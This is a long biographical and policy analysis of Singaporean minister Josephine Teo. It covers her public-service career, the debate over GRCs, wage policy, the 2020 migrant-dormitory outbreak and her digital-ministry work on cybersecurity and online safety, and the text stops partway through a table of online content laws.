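# Josephine Teo: from public servant and MP to Singapore's digital minister

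## Education, early career and entry into Parliament, 1968 to 2011

Josephine Teo (born 1968) is Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information. She has led that ministry since May 2021 and is also in charge of cybersecurity and Smart Nation, the national programme for using digital technology in government, the economy and daily life. She has sat in Parliament since 2006 for the People's Action Party (PAP), which has governed Singapore since 1959. Before politics she worked in public agencies for about fourteen years, and she joined the labour movement five months before she became an MP.

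Most Singaporean MPs win their seats in teams. In a Group Representation Constituency (GRC), each party puts up a slate of candidates, voters choose between the slates, and the winning slate takes every seat. Each slate must include at least one candidate from a minority community that the government specifies in advance. The Government of Singapore's *Parliamentary Elections (Declaration and Designation of Group Representation Constituencies) Order 2025* (2025), for example, gave Teo's present constituency, Jalan Besar, four seats and required each slate there to include a Malay candidate. If only one slate is nominated, its members become MPs without a vote, which Singaporeans call a walkover.

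The prime minister chooses political office-holders from among the MPs, so winning a seat for the governing party does not by itself bring a post in the government. A Minister of State is a junior member of a ministry's leadership, a Senior Minister of State ranks one step higher, and a full Minister heads a ministry or helps to run one as its "second minister". Teo held none of these posts in her first five years in Parliament.

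### A scholarship and ten years at the Economic Development Board

Teo attended Dunman High School, Raffles Junior College and then the National University of Singapore, where she took a bachelor of arts degree in 1990 and an honours degree in social sciences in 1991. She won the university's Rachel Meyer Book Prize as the best woman student of 1990, according to the Parliament of Singapore's *Mrs Josephine Teo*, a curriculum vitae from her time as Minister for Manpower. In 1992 she took a master's degree in economics at the London School of Economics on a scholarship from the Economic Development Board (EDB), the agency that seeks investment for Singapore. Such scholarships usually require the holder to work for the sponsor for some years, and Teo joined the EDB that year.

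Teo's own recollections of this period are slight. When Loh asked about her favourite subject at junior college in *International Women's Day Edition*, a student interview, Teo replied that it was "not academic" and talked about basketball and learning to get along with people. She also told Loh that the "potential to do good at scale" excited her about politics. The PAP's profile of her traces her belief in public service to student backpacking trips, on which she saw poor communities in countries rich in natural resources. Both accounts date from after she became a minister, and the party's is promotional, so they are better evidence of how she explains her career now than of what she thought at twenty-two.

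She stayed at the EDB until 2002. She began in enterprise development, the board's work of building up companies. The EDB then posted her to Suzhou, in eastern China, where the Chinese and Singaporean governments were developing an industrial park together, and she looked after marketing resources for the Singapore team. On her return she became the board's head of human resources. She then held the same job at the state's Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR) from 2002 to 2006.

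"Public servant" is the accurate term for Teo before 2006, although careers like hers are often called "civil service". In Singapore, the civil service properly covers only ministry staff, while public servants also include those who work for statutory boards such as the EDB and A*STAR. Each statutory board has its own founding law, staff and governing board, and answers to a ministry without being part of it. For example, the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Board Changes at the Agency for Science, Technology and Research* (2024) shows that the ministry chose the members of both boards. Its new appointees at A*STAR included the head of the infrastructure business at Keppel, a Singapore company, and an official from the central bank.

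### The unions and tripartism

In November 2005, while still at A*STAR, Teo became director of human resources in the Administration and Research Unit of the National Trades Union Congress (NTUC), Singapore's union federation. The NTUC works closely with the PAP and does not bargain against the government as readers from Europe or North America might expect. From 2007 its secretary-general, Lim Swee Say, was also a government minister. The government, employers and unions settle wages, training and employment rules by agreement, a practice known as tripartism.

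A case Teo later described illustrates the method. Wong Mee Lan, a 59-year-old cleaner, worked for a contractor that cleaned for the port operator PSA. Buyers of cleaning services usually picked the lowest bid, so contractors had no reason to train their staff. In 2010 the labour movement's job-placement and training institute, e2i, persuaded PSA to weigh quality as well as price when it awarded the contract. Wong's employer won on those terms, trained its staff and bought better machines, and then raised her pay from S$800 to S$1,050 a month. The state added S$2,100 a year through Workfare, its income supplement for low-paid workers. PSA and the contractor took part voluntarily, which makes the approach attractive to employers but also limits it, because a buyer who prefers the cheapest bid can stay out.

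### The 2006 walkover and the argument over GRCs

Teo was one of five PAP candidates nominated in Bishan–Toa Payoh GRC on 27 April 2006 for that year's general election. No other party put up a team, so the five were elected unopposed. The constituency had also been uncontested in 2001. The Parliament of Singapore's *Mrs Josephine Teo*, the official list of her seats and posts, dates her membership from nomination day, nine days before polling elsewhere in the country.

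Teo had been an MP since 2006 but first fought a contested election on 7 May 2011. Her PAP team in Bishan–Toa Payoh won about 57% of the vote against a Singapore People's Party team led by Chiam See Tong, a veteran opposition MP. Two weeks later she received her first government post. Some short biographies conflate her entry into Parliament with these later events.

Her team won about 74% of the vote in the same constituency in 2015. She moved to Jalan Besar GRC for the 2020 election, where the PAP slate won 65.4% (64,631 of 98,892 votes; Government Gazette, *Statement of the Poll after Counting the Ballots*, 2020). The PAP slate there won 75.2% in 2025 (70,602 of 93,869 votes; Government Gazette, *Statement of Poll*, 2025).

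Her entry in 2006 is a good test of the long-running argument about GRCs. Defenders say the system guarantees minority MPs in a country with a large Chinese majority, where single-member contests might return very few. They add that it helps recruit able people, who are more willing to give up a secure career to stand beside an established minister than to stand alone. Critics see this recruitment benefit as the problem, because a newcomer can reach Parliament on a senior colleague's popularity or, if nobody opposes the slate, without a vote.

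Teo belongs to the Chinese majority and did not fill her team's minority place, so her case is relevant only to recruitment. She fits the defenders' description of a recruit well, as she was a 37-year-old human resources manager from the public sector with no electoral experience, and she went on to run several ministries. Nobody can know whether she would have stood in a single-member seat.

The critics have the stronger evidence on walkovers. Electoral Geography's *Singapore. Legislative Election, 2006* lists contests in all nine single-member seats but in only seven of the fourteen GRCs. The seven uncontested GRCs held 37 of Parliament's 84 seats and about 43% of the electorate. Defenders can fairly answer that no rule stopped the opposition from standing, but a challenger in Bishan–Toa Payoh needed five willing candidates, including one from the right minority, and a deposit of S$13,500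 for each, or S$67,500 in all. Those requirements are a real deterrent for small parties, and the 2006 results are what one would expect if they kept challengers out of GRCs.

Walkovers have since become rare. Cheong (2025) reported in *Surprise moves by heavyweights, multi-cornered fights* that the PAP took Marine Parade–Braddell Heights GRC unopposed in 2025, and Vulcan Post counted this as the first walkover since 2011. The objection about newcomers does not depend on walkovers, though. Teo led the Jalan Besar slate that year, in the position senior ministers had held on her own slate in 2006. According to Petir's *GE2025* (2025), an article in the PAP's magazine, her slate included Shawn Loh, a first-time candidate who was also 37 and had been a senior civil servant. Voters there could cast a ballot, but they could not elect Teo without also electing Loh.

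### First term: union office and the question of low pay

As a backbencher, Teo kept working for the unions. She was executive secretary of the Singapore Industrial and Services Employees' Union from 2006 to 2011 and an Assistant Secretary-General of the NTUC from 2007 to 2011. In Parliament, she chaired the PAP MPs' committee on education and sat on the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending. From 2009 to 2011 she was chief executive of Business China, a non-profit body. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, and the Chinese premier Wen Jiabao had launched it to keep Singaporeans well versed in both Chinese and Western culture.

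Her most substantial policy work of the term was on the Economic Strategies Committee, which the government set up in May 2009 to plan for the decade after the financial crisis. Teo represented the labour movement on it and co-chaired its sub-committee on inclusive growth, meaning growth that also raises the incomes of low-paid workers. She was one of 25 people who signed the final report.

The Economic Strategies Committee (2010) began from a weakness in Singapore's recent record. The economy had grown by about 5% a year, but mostly by adding workers, many of them foreign, while productivity rose by only 1% a year. Median incomes had gone up by more than 20% in real terms over the decade. For households a fifth of the way up the income ladder the figure was about 10%, before government transfers. The committee wanted productivity growth of 2 to 3% a year, and it held that nothing else could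 raise real wages for long. (It also said this would lift productivity by a third in ten years, which is true only at the top of the range; 2% a year compounds to about 22%.)

Following this reasoning, the committee recommended larger Workfare payments for the low-paid, with stronger incentives for older people to stay in work. It also asked for extra help with training, because Workfare alone "does not directly lift" people out of low-wage jobs. It wanted the government to raise, in stages, the levy that employers pay for each foreign worker. Foreign workers made up almost a third of the workforce, and the committee argued that firms had little reason to invest in machinery or in the skills of low-income Singaporeans while they could hire foreign workers so easily. It preferred a higher levy to a tighter quota because fast-growing firms could still hire if they were willing to pay. The government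 quickly adopted much of this advice. According to the Ministry of Finance's *Recommendations by Economic Strategic Committee*, levies began to rise on 1 July 2010, Workfare payments grew, and a training scheme for older low-wage workers started.

On 12 January 2011, Teo introduced a motion in Parliament calling on the government to keep doing more for low-skilled and low-wage workers. She used part of her opening speech, which the NTUC published as *Parliament Motion by Mrs Josephine Teo* (Teo, 2011), to argue against a legal minimum wage. She said a minimum wage has an effect only if it forces some employers to pay above the market rate, so it acts as a tax on employment that falls most heavily on the jobs of the lowest-paid. She also expected that some workers would accept illegal pay below the minimum and that some small firms would close. She preferred training and Workfare, which the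 government pays for, and called this being "pro-worker in a pro-business way".

Teo pressed the government to do more for low-wage workers. A 50-year-old earning S$1,000 a month received S$1,400 a year from Workfare, but S$1,000 of that went into a compulsory savings account, leaving about S$33 a month in cash. Teo asked for a larger cash share, a bonus in years of good growth and another for families with two or more members on the scheme. She also wanted the government to use its own purchasing to discourage lowest-price contracts, and to extend an NTUC productivity programme from 25,000 low-wage workers to at least 100,000 within five years.

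Low Thia Khiang, the leader of the opposition Workers' Party, suggested in the debate that the existing programmes offered more hope than concrete improvement. Teo replied in *Summing Up Speech on Inclusive Growth* (Teo, 2011) that e2i had helped 32,000 people into jobs, that 4,000 workers were in the scheme for better cleaning and service contracts, and that 15,000 were "benefiting" from the productivity programme. The last figure was generous, because her opening speech had described those 15,000 as people who would gain as projects went ahead, and the programme was then five months old. The totals also cannot separate the effect of the schemes from that of the recovery, which had cut unemployment among residents from 4.8% to 3.1% in a year.

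The Workers' Party made a more careful objection in a parliamentary speech on inclusive growth. The speaker accepted that training would help some people, but doubted that every job could become productive enough to pay fairly, or that every worker could learn the skills for a better one. The speaker therefore wanted Parliament to track the results before dismissing a minimum wage. This is the weak point in Teo's argument, because her method depends on productivity gains and some cleaning or security work may offer few.

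Teo told the House that a consensus against the minimum wage had emerged. She counted Low's suggestions for improving Workfare as a sign that he preferred Workfare to a minimum wage, "at least for now". This was weak evidence of a consensus in a chamber where the PAP had won 82 of the 84 elected seats, 37 of them by walkover. The House passed her motion. Four months later, on 21 May 2011, she became Minister of State for Finance and for Transport.

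## From junior minister to Manpower Minister, 2011 to 2021

Teo spent six years in junior posts, often two or three at a time, before she became a full minister in May 2017. The Parliament of Singapore gives the following dates for her appointments in this period.

| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
| Minister of State, Finance and Transport | 21 May 2011 to 31 August 2013 |
| Senior Minister of State, Finance | 1 September 2013 to 30 September 2015 |
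| Senior Minister of State, Transport | 1 September 2013 to 30 April 2017 |
| Senior Minister of State, Foreign Affairs and Prime Minister's Office | 1 October 2015 to 30 April 2017 |
| Minister, Prime Minister's Office, and Second Minister for Manpower | 1 May 2017 to 30 April 2018 |
| Second Minister for Foreign Affairs | 1 May 2017 to 10 September 2017 |
| Second Minister for Home Affairs | 11 September 2017 to 23 May 2025 |
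| Minister for Manpower | 1 May 2018 to 14 May 2021 |

### Airports, buses, pensioners and births

At Transport, Teo chaired the Changi 2036 Steering Committee, which planned the long-term growth of Singapore's airport. In August 2013 the government announced the main decisions, which were to build a fifth terminal for about 50 million passengers a year and to add a third runway by lengthening an existing military one and opening it to civilian flights. Terminal 5 was to open in the mid-2020s. The pandemic then stopped work for two years, builders broke ground in May 2025, and the terminal is now due to open in the mid-2030s.

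The ministry also changed how Singapore pays for its buses. Until 2016 two companies, SBS Transit and SMRT, owned their buses, kept the fares and bore the losses on quiet routes, so they had little reason to run more buses than required. Under the contracting model that the government announced in 2014, the state owns the buses and depots, plans the routes and keeps the fares. Companies bid to run a group of routes for a fee, usually for five years, and lose money if they miss punctuality targets. Two British-linked operators, Tower Transit and Go-Ahead, entered the market this way. Taxpayers now cover the gap when fares fall short of the fees. As deputy to the transport minister, Lui Tuck Yew, Teo shared responsibility for the reform.

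Her main task at Finance was the Pioneer Generation Package of 2014, an S$8 billion fund for about 450,000 citizens born before 1950. It gave them cheaper outpatient care, help with health insurance premiums and yearly payments into their medical savings for life. Teo helped lead the task force that explained the benefits, partly through volunteers who visited people at home. Eligibility depended on age and length of citizenship, so well-off pensioners received the package too.

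From October 2015 she looked after marriage and parenthood policy in the Prime Minister's Office. In 2016 she announced that employers would have to grant a second week of paid paternity leave from 2017, and that fathers could share up to four weeks of their wives' maternity leave instead of one. Fertility kept falling, from 1.24 children per woman in 2015 to 1.16 in 2017 and 1.10 in 2020, though leave is only one influence on births. In October 2016 an interviewer asked whether couples got public flats early enough to start a family. She replied that people need only a small space to have sex, but said in 2019 that she should not have made the remark.

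### Home Affairs

The Ministry of Home Affairs runs the police, prisons and border control. As its second minister, Teo took two security laws through Parliament. The Infrastructure Protection Act of 2017 makes developers of certain large buildings plan for terrorist attacks before construction starts. The Public Order and Safety (Special Powers) Act of 2018 lets the minister authorise the police to order people near a "serious incident" to stop filming or sending messages about the police operation.

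Teo argued for the 2018 law by saying that live footage can show attackers where the police are. Critics replied that the Act covers much more than terrorism, and they had a point, since its examples of a serious incident include a large sit-down protest that blocks traffic for days. In 2023 she introduced the Online Criminal Harms Act, which targets scams and other online crime.

### The dispute over low pay

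When Teo took over the Ministry of Manpower in May 2018, Singapore had no general minimum wage. It had Workfare and the Progressive Wage Model, which sets minimum pay by sector, with higher minimums for workers with more training or responsibility. The model applied to citizens and permanent residents in cleaning, security and landscaping. Regulators enforced it through licences, so a cleaning company that paid less than the minimum could not legally operate.

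*The Role of Tripartism in Singapore's Progressive Wage Model* (Ho, 2023), a case study to which the ministry, unions and employers contributed, explains why the government accepted legal pay floors. Cleaning companies won contracts with low bids and then rehired the same people for less. Median monthly pay for cleaners and labourers fell from S$1,044 in 2001 to S$954 in 2007. The union programmes Teo had promoted as a backbencher depended on buyers' willingness to cooperate, and a union official who worked on them later called progress "painfully slow".

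At a conference on 26 October 2018, Teo repeated her 2011 warnings that a minimum wage would lead to job losses and to some people accepting illegally low pay. According to *S'pore's income inequality gap is "problem of success"* (Lee, 2018), she said that Workfare carried neither risk, because the state paid for it, and that progressive wages then gave workers a way to advance. Two weeks later, in the opinion article *Workfare and the Singapore approach to tackling wage inequality* (Teo, 2018), she added that both employers and workers accept progressive wages because they negotiate them together.

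Tommy Koh, a senior diplomat, told her at the conference that Hong Kong, Japan and South Korea had adopted minimum wages without the unemployment or illegal work she feared. Teo replied with the story of an elderly security guard in Hong Kong who lost his job to a younger man after the minimum wage came in, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

Koh's deeper argument was that the low-paid earned little because Singapore had admitted about a million low-wage foreign workers to compete with them, not because their productivity was low (Yahya, 2018, *Some have called for a minimum wage*). If he was right, training alone would not fix the problem. He also pointed to people the model did not cover, such as a petrol station attendant who told him he earned S$1,000 a month.

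The Workers' Party turned this case into a specific proposal in its 2020 manifesto, which called for minimum take-home pay of S$1,300 a month for full-time work. The party tied the figure to what an average four-person household spent on basic needs. In October 2020, Teo and the NTUC's secretary-general announced a task force to extend progressive wages to more sectors. Pritam Singh, the Workers' Party leader, responded that this was taking "too long". Zheng (2020) reported in *Pritam Singh urges new taskforce to consider S$1,300 minimum wage* that Singh wanted the minimum as a "parallel endeavour" and did not ask the government to give up the wage ladders.

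The table compares the schemes using Teo's own example of a 65-year-old earning S$1,200 a month. He received S$300 from Workfare, of which S$120 was in cash and S$180 went into the Central Provident Fund (CPF), the compulsory savings system. The table assumes that he has just passed 65, when a worker's own CPF contribution was 5% of pay. It uses 2018 rates for Workfare and progressive wages, and the Workers' Party's 2020 figure.

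| Scheme | Monthly wage before CPF | Cash in hand |
|---|---|---|
| None | S$1,200 | S$1,140 |
| Workfare | S$1,200 | S$1,260, plus S$180 in CPF |
| Progressive wage, landscaping | At least S$1,300 | At least S$1,235 before Workfare |
| Progressive wage, basic indoor cleaning | S$1,200 (the floor was S$1,120) | S$1,140 before Workfare |
| Workers' Party minimum | About S$1,368 | S$1,300 before any Workfare |

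Workfare brings this man within S$40 of the opposition's target in cash and adds more to his savings. The main difference is who pays. But Teo had picked an age at which Workfare paid the most. Most workers under 35 got nothing from it, and they paid 20% of their wages into the CPF, so a young worker needed S$1,625 before deductions to take home S$1,300. It therefore mattered whether the party meant pay before or after deductions, as Zaqy Mohamad, Teo's junior minister, asked in an exchange reported by Mothership (2020). The party's manifesto said take-home pay, but some of its later statements left the point unclear.

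The two sides also disagreed about how many people the proposal would help. About 100,000 workers earned less than S$1,300. Koh Poh Koon, a junior minister and NTUC official, told Parliament that the number fell to 56,000 after counting Workfare and employers' CPF contributions, and that 32,000 of the low-paid worked full time. Ho notes that the 56,000 figure does not measure take-home pay, which requires subtracting workers' own CPF contributions instead of adding their employers'. The government's count therefore understated how many people would benefit.

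In the debate on 15 October, which he published as *Overview of Government's Strategy to Emerge Stronger from the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Singh, 2020), Singh still used the low number to support his case. He argued that if only 1.7% of the workforce earned so little, employers could afford to raise their pay at once. Koh Poh Koon answered that some of them were relatives helping at a family food stall for perhaps S$700 a month, and asked how the law could force a father to pay his son more. He also objected that the party's minimum wage excluded foreign workers, though the progressive wage floors also excluded them.

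### What happened to pay and jobs

The best early evidence on the progressive wage model comes from Ler and Png (2018), in *Ask*, a newspaper column based on Ler's undergraduate thesis. They compared cleaners and guards with people in similar low-paid jobs, such as kitchen assistants, before and after the model began. By 2016 total pay was about 20% higher for cleaners and 15% higher for guards than it would otherwise have been. They found no statistically significant effect on employment. They warned that kitchen assistants may have moved into cleaning, which would distort the comparison. They also warned that limits on foreign labour stopped employers from replacing local staff.

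These results support the policy Teo defended but weaken her argument against a legal minimum wage. A progressive wage floor is a minimum wage for one sector, so if it raised cleaners' pay by a fifth without visible job losses, the claim that a legal minimum puts the low-paid out of work needs more support than she gave it. Her better defence is that unions and employers negotiate each floor and so are less likely to set it too high.

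Teo was selective with the official figures. Leon Perera, a Workers' Party MP, asked what the model had done to employment. In *Written Response by Mrs Josephine Teo, Minister for Manpower, to Parliamentary Question* (Teo, 2019), she answered that too many other factors affected job numbers to tell, but reported that real pay had risen between 2011 and 2016 by 32% for cleaners, 36% for guards and 16% for landscape workers. The pay figures need the same caution, since guards' wage floors became compulsory only in September 2016, at the end of the period.

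Ho reports that most reviews of research abroad find that minimum wages cause little or no overall loss of jobs, although young workers and industries exposed to foreign competition may suffer more. He sees a particular risk in Singapore, where many low-paid workers are older people with little schooling. The evidence on Workfare's employment effects is firmer. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *The Impact Of The Workfare Income Supplement Scheme on Individuals' Labour Outcomes* (2014) found that the scheme drew less-educated people, especially older ones, into work.

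In August 2021, three months after Teo left the ministry, the government accepted the plan of the task force she had announced. Progressive wages would spread to retail, food services and waste collection, and to drivers and clerks in every sector. From September 2022, any firm that employed foreigners also had to pay each full-time local worker at least S$1,400 a month. Ho puts the combined coverage at 82% of lower-wage employees, up from about 10%. This brought Singapore close to a general minimum wage, though the government did not call it one. After CPF contributions, however, most younger workers earning S$1,400 took home S$1,120, well short of what the Workers' Party had asked for. In *Local Qualifying Salary and Minimum Wage*, Giam, a Workers' Party MP, also suggested linking the floor to household spending on basic needs, so that it would rise with prices.

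Low pay has since grown faster than median pay. Real income at the 20th percentile rose 10.1% from 2021 to 2025, against 7.4% at the median, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Effect of PWM Wage Levels* (2026). Resident unemployment was 2.9% at the end of 2025 (Ministry of Manpower, 2026). The government has paid part of employers' wage increases since 2022, so these figures cannot show how well the wage floors would work without a subsidy. Enforcement is also patchy. A union leader told Rashid (2025), in *Progressive Wage Model*, that some security agencies had deployed guards without the proper ranks.

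### Working longer

The tripartite method worked more smoothly on retirement. In 2019 a group of officials, employers and unionists agreed to raise the retirement age from 62 to 65 and the re-employment age from 67 to 70 by 2030. In Singapore the retirement age is the youngest age at which an employer may retire someone because of age. After that, the employer must offer eligible staff further work until the re-employment age, though possibly on new terms. The group also agreed to raise CPF contributions for older workers in stages.

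The retirement and re-employment ages both rose by one year in July 2022. Economists at the ministry later compared about 180,000 residents born between 1959 and 1961 with an older group. According to VnExpress' *Singapore's higher retirement age keeps more seniors in workforce*, the higher retirement age added 0.4 percentage points to the employment rate of the people it affected, and the higher re-employment age added 0.7 points. These gains are small, as one would expect where labour is short and many firms already keep older staff.

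### The outbreak in the dormitories

Teo faced her hardest test as Manpower Minister in 2020. About 323,000 migrant workers, most of them men from South Asia and China who worked in construction and shipyards, lived in dormitories that her ministry regulated. The rules required 4.5 square metres per resident, including kitchens and toilets, but did not limit the number of people in a room. Rooms often held twelve to twenty men.

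The ministry acted early. Zaqy told Parliament that from 29 January it had asked licensed dormitories to set aside space for isolation. A first cluster in early February involved five workers, only two of whom lived in dormitories. On 23 March the migrant workers' group Transient Workers Count Too warned in a letter to *The Straits Times* that crowded rooms and packed lorries made a larger cluster likely.

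Within two weeks, on 5 April, Teo announced that the government was isolating two dormitories, S11@Punggol and Westlite Toh Guan, which housed 19,800 residents between them, according to del Rosario (2020) in *Covid-19*. By 25 April it had isolated 25 dormitories and stopped residents of the others from going out to work. The lockdowns protected the rest of the city, but they shut healthy men in with infected ones. Amnesty International called the situation a "recipe for disaster". Officials began moving healthy workers to army camps, empty public flats and floating hotels, and had rehoused more than 20,000 people by mid-May, according to Yuen (2020) in *20,000 migrant workers to recover and be discharged by end-May 2020*.

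On 4 May Teo defended the response in Parliament. Singapore then had 18,205 cases, about 90% of them among work permit holders. *Ministers defend Singapore's handling of Covid-19 outbreak as cases surge past 18,000*, by Sim and Kok, quotes her as saying that migrant workers had been "on our radar" since January and that the authorities had dealt with the outbreak "squarely and quickly" once it became clear. She promised to look at raising housing standards, and the government promised a full review after the crisis.

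Anthea Ong, a non-party MP, asked whether the government would consider apologising to the workers for their conditions. Teo answered that the workers wanted to know how to stay well, get paid and send money home, and that none of them had "demanded an apology" (Zhang, 2020, *I have not come across one single migrant worker himself*). Her account of their immediate worries is believable, but it did not answer Ong, who had asked what the government owed them. Their silence also proves little, since these men were under lockdown and needed permits from Teo's ministry to stay in the country.

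Tommy Koh had meanwhile called the dormitories "third world" and "a time bomb waiting to explode". *Labour Day Statement* (2020), by the Singaporean migrant workers' charity HOME, argued that the outbreak had exposed structural problems and that policy should start from workers' rights instead of a calculation of costs and benefits. Tan Chuan-Jin, the Speaker of Parliament and a former manpower minister, told The Straits Times (2020) that bad conditions existed but that people should not generalise from them. The government could fairly say that large purpose-built dormitories were better than the makeshift housing of earlier years, but this doesn't answer the critics' main point, because a respiratory virus still spreads in a clean, well-run dormitory if a dozen men sleep in each room.

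Swab tests had found 54,505 infections among dormitory residents, out of about 58,000 in the whole country, according to figures the ministries published in December 2020. Antibody tests found past infections in another 98,289 residents. Together these made up 47% of all dormitory residents, nearly three times the number in the daily case counts. Few residents died, mainly because they were young and the state tested and treated them, and they accounted for only a small part of the national toll, which was then 29. The restrictions lasted much longer than the outbreak, and when Teo left the ministry in May 2021 most residents still could not move freely around the city.

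In September 2021 the government set new standards for future dormitories: at most 12 residents per room, at least 4.2 square metres of living space per resident, excluding shared facilities, and one toilet for every six residents. Older dormitories have until 2030 to meet a lower interim standard, which includes 3.6 square metres per resident, and until 2040 to meet the full one. The critics had been right about crowding, and the government has in effect accepted this, though some workers will wait twenty years from the outbreak for the full standard.

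The government's White Paper on the pandemic, published in March 2023, conceded more than Teo had in 2020. It listed the dormitories among the things the state could have handled better and acknowledged that the early precautions had not been enough for people living so close together.

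## Running the digital ministry: Smart Nation, cybersecurity and online safety since 2021

On 15 May 2021, Teo left the Ministry of Manpower and succeeded S. Iswaran at the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI). She also took over the Cyber Security Agency (CSA) from Iswaran and the Smart Nation programme from Vivian Balakrishnan, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments (April 2021)* (2021).

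MCI made policy for the digital economy and ran the government's public communications. Its main regulator is the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a statutory board that licenses telecoms companies and broadcasters, enforces content rules and promotes the industries it regulates. The CSA protects the computer systems behind essential services such as power and banking. The Government Technology Agency (GovTech) builds the state's own digital services, including Singpass, the login that residents use for official business. GovTech was part of MCI until 2017, when the government moved it to the Prime Minister's Office to work on Smart Nation. In 2021 Teo was therefore responsible for digital policy that was divided between MCI and the Prime Minister's Office.

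In October 2023, the government combined MCI's digital development staff with the Smart Nation group in the Prime Minister's Office to form one larger Smart Nation group, according to MDDI's *Smart Nation and Digital Government Group and MCI to merge* (2023). The larger group formally stayed in the Prime Minister's Office, but MCI ran it. IMDA, the CSA and GovTech kept their existing status and structures.

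MCI became the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) on 8 July 2024. *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments (May 2024)* (Prime Minister's Office, 2024) said the new name reflected the ministry's role in driving the national digital agenda. The ministry kept its older work on media and public communications. In a written answer to Parliament, MDDI (2024) called the name a "natural progression" from the merger, so the renaming moved no work between offices.

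Teo's formal responsibility for Smart Nation changed more than her job title suggests. The May 2024 list placed the Smart Nation Group under Senior Minister Teo Chee Hean and described her as assisting and advising the prime minister on Smart Nation strategy. Teo Chee Hean retired a year later, and the Parliament of Singapore lists Josephine Teo as minister in charge of both cybersecurity and the Smart Nation Group from 23 May 2025, the day she left Home Affairs. In that reshuffle, Jasmin Lau, a newly elected MP, joined MDDI as Minister of State, and Janil Puthucheary left the ministry, where he had overseen GovTech.

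The next reshuffle took effect on 27 July 2026, with no announced change to Teo's posts. Lau became Acting Minister for Manpower, Teo's old ministry, and rose to Senior Minister of State at MDDI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments* (2026). Lau is also the minister in charge of GovTech. Teo was still in office on 17 November, when CNA's *Singapore to safeguard access to critical AI infrastructure* (2026) reported her assurances to businesses about advanced chips.

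### Smart Nation 2.0 and the identity numbers

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong launched Smart Nation 2.0 on 1 October 2024, ten years after the original programme began. Its three goals are trust, growth and community. Trust means people are safe online and can rely on digital systems. Growth means businesses and workers gain from new technology, and community means technology helps people connect and excludes fewer of them.

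One promise under the trust goal was an agency for victims of online abuse. Teo later set a date of the first half of 2026, Yau reported in *Singapore to set up online safety commission in first half of 2026*. The Online Safety Commission opened on 29 June 2026, just within that deadline. Results for the growth goal are harder to credit to the plan. IMDA put the digital economy at 18.6% of GDP in 2024, but the plan was only three months old at the end of that year.

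Ten weeks after the launch, the government itself damaged trust. On 9 December 2024 the Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority (ACRA), which keeps the companies register, opened a new version of its business portal, Bizfile. Anyone could enter a name on a free search page and see the full national identity numbers of people on the register. ACRA switched the search off on 13 December, after users had run more than 500,000 searches.

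Singaporeans had good reason to be alarmed, because since 2019 the privacy regulator had told most organisations not to collect identity numbers without need, and many showed only the last four characters. Teo's ministry wanted to change this practice. It reasoned that a number known to employers, clinics and landlords cannot work as a password, and that hiding part of the number gives false comfort because someone who knows a person's year of birth can often work out the rest. In July 2024 it told agencies in a circular to stop planning new uses of partly hidden numbers. ACRA took this as an instruction to display full numbers in the search results.

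Teo apologised on 19 December alongside Indranee Rajah, the second minister for finance, whose ministry oversees ACRA. Teo said her ministry had not meant agencies to disclose the numbers widely and had planned to educate the public before changing the practice. A review panel under Leo Yip, the head of the civil service, reported in March 2025. It found that the ministry should have written its circular more clearly, and that ACRA had misread it and had not properly weighed the privacy risk of the search page. It found no deliberate wrongdoing. The panel's independence was limited because its members were senior officials reviewing other officials, though it did blame both the ministry and ACRA.

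The ministry was right that identity numbers make bad passwords, but this doesn't excuse the exposure. Some private firms were still using the numbers to verify customers that December, so publishing them created a risk that the policy was supposed to remove. The privacy regulator and the CSA did not jointly advise organisations to stop using them this way until June 2025.

### Cybersecurity

The Cybersecurity Act of 2018 let the CSA set security rules for the owners of critical computer systems. By 2024 many essential services ran partly on rented cloud computing or on suppliers' machines, which the Act covered poorly. Parliament passed amendments on 7 May 2024 to close this gap. A company that provides an essential service through someone else's computers is now responsible for the security of those computers and must get binding commitments from the supplier. Owners of critical systems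 must also report more kinds of incident, including some that begin with suppliers.

The amendments extended the CSA's authority to major cloud and data-centre providers, bodies such as universities that hold sensitive information, and systems that are critical only for a time, such as those used to distribute vaccines in a pandemic. The case for this is that attackers can enter through whichever connected system is weakest. The change also raises compliance costs and gives the CSA wider discretion over whom to regulate.

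On 18 July 2025 K. Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, announced that a hacking group called UNC3886 was attacking Singapore's critical infrastructure. The American security company Mandiant had described the group as a spying operation with links to China. Shanmugam did not name a country, and the Chinese embassy rejected any connection.

The government released the details in stages. In February 2026 the CSA and IMDA disclosed that the group had targeted all four main telecoms companies: Singtel, StarHub, M1 and Simba. The attackers had used a previously unknown flaw to get past a firewall and taken a small amount of technical data. More than 100 specialists from six agencies spent about eleven months containing them. The agencies found no evidence that the attackers had disrupted services or stolen customer records. Teo said the damage had so far been smaller than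 in comparable attacks abroad, but warned against celebrating.

Naming the group early gave other operators a reason to check their systems, and withholding the targets' names avoided telling the attackers how much the defenders knew. The drawback is that the public has to rely on the government's account of how little the group took.

The agencies have since begun sharing "weak signals", suspicious data that nobody has yet shown to be malicious, according to Devaraj (2026) in *Sharing ‘weak signals’ early vital as cyber threat actors refine tactics*. Telecompaper's *Singapore to update critical infrastructure rules and introduce cloud code* reports that the CSA also plans to add guidance on simulated attacks, penetration testing and threat hunting to its code for critical systems, and to issue a separate code for cloud services.

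Since September 2026, the monthly number of reported cyber incidents has been three times the January to August average, according to Xinhua's *Singapore sees reported cyber incidents triple since September* (2026). The CSA saw no coordinated campaign against Singapore and attributed the rise to a global wave of opportunistic attacks, some of them through suppliers. It added that AI could shorten the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it. In October, Teo argued that governments could not deal with such threats alone. *Governments alone cannot solve emerging cyber threats* (Ng, 2026) gives two examples of her approach: work with Google on an AI model that detects scams, and a grant to help organisations prepare for quantum computers, which could break some of today's encryption.

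### Four laws on online content

Since 2022, Parliament has passed four laws that let officials order the removal of online material. Teo's ministry is responsible for the first. She introduced the second as a Home Affairs minister. The third amended election law, and her ministry shares responsibility for the fourth.

| Law | Who gives the orders | Who must obey | Penalty for disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|
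| Online safety amendments to the Broadcasting Act, November 2022 | IMDA | Social media services, then internet providers if a service refuses | Fine of up to S$1 million for a service |
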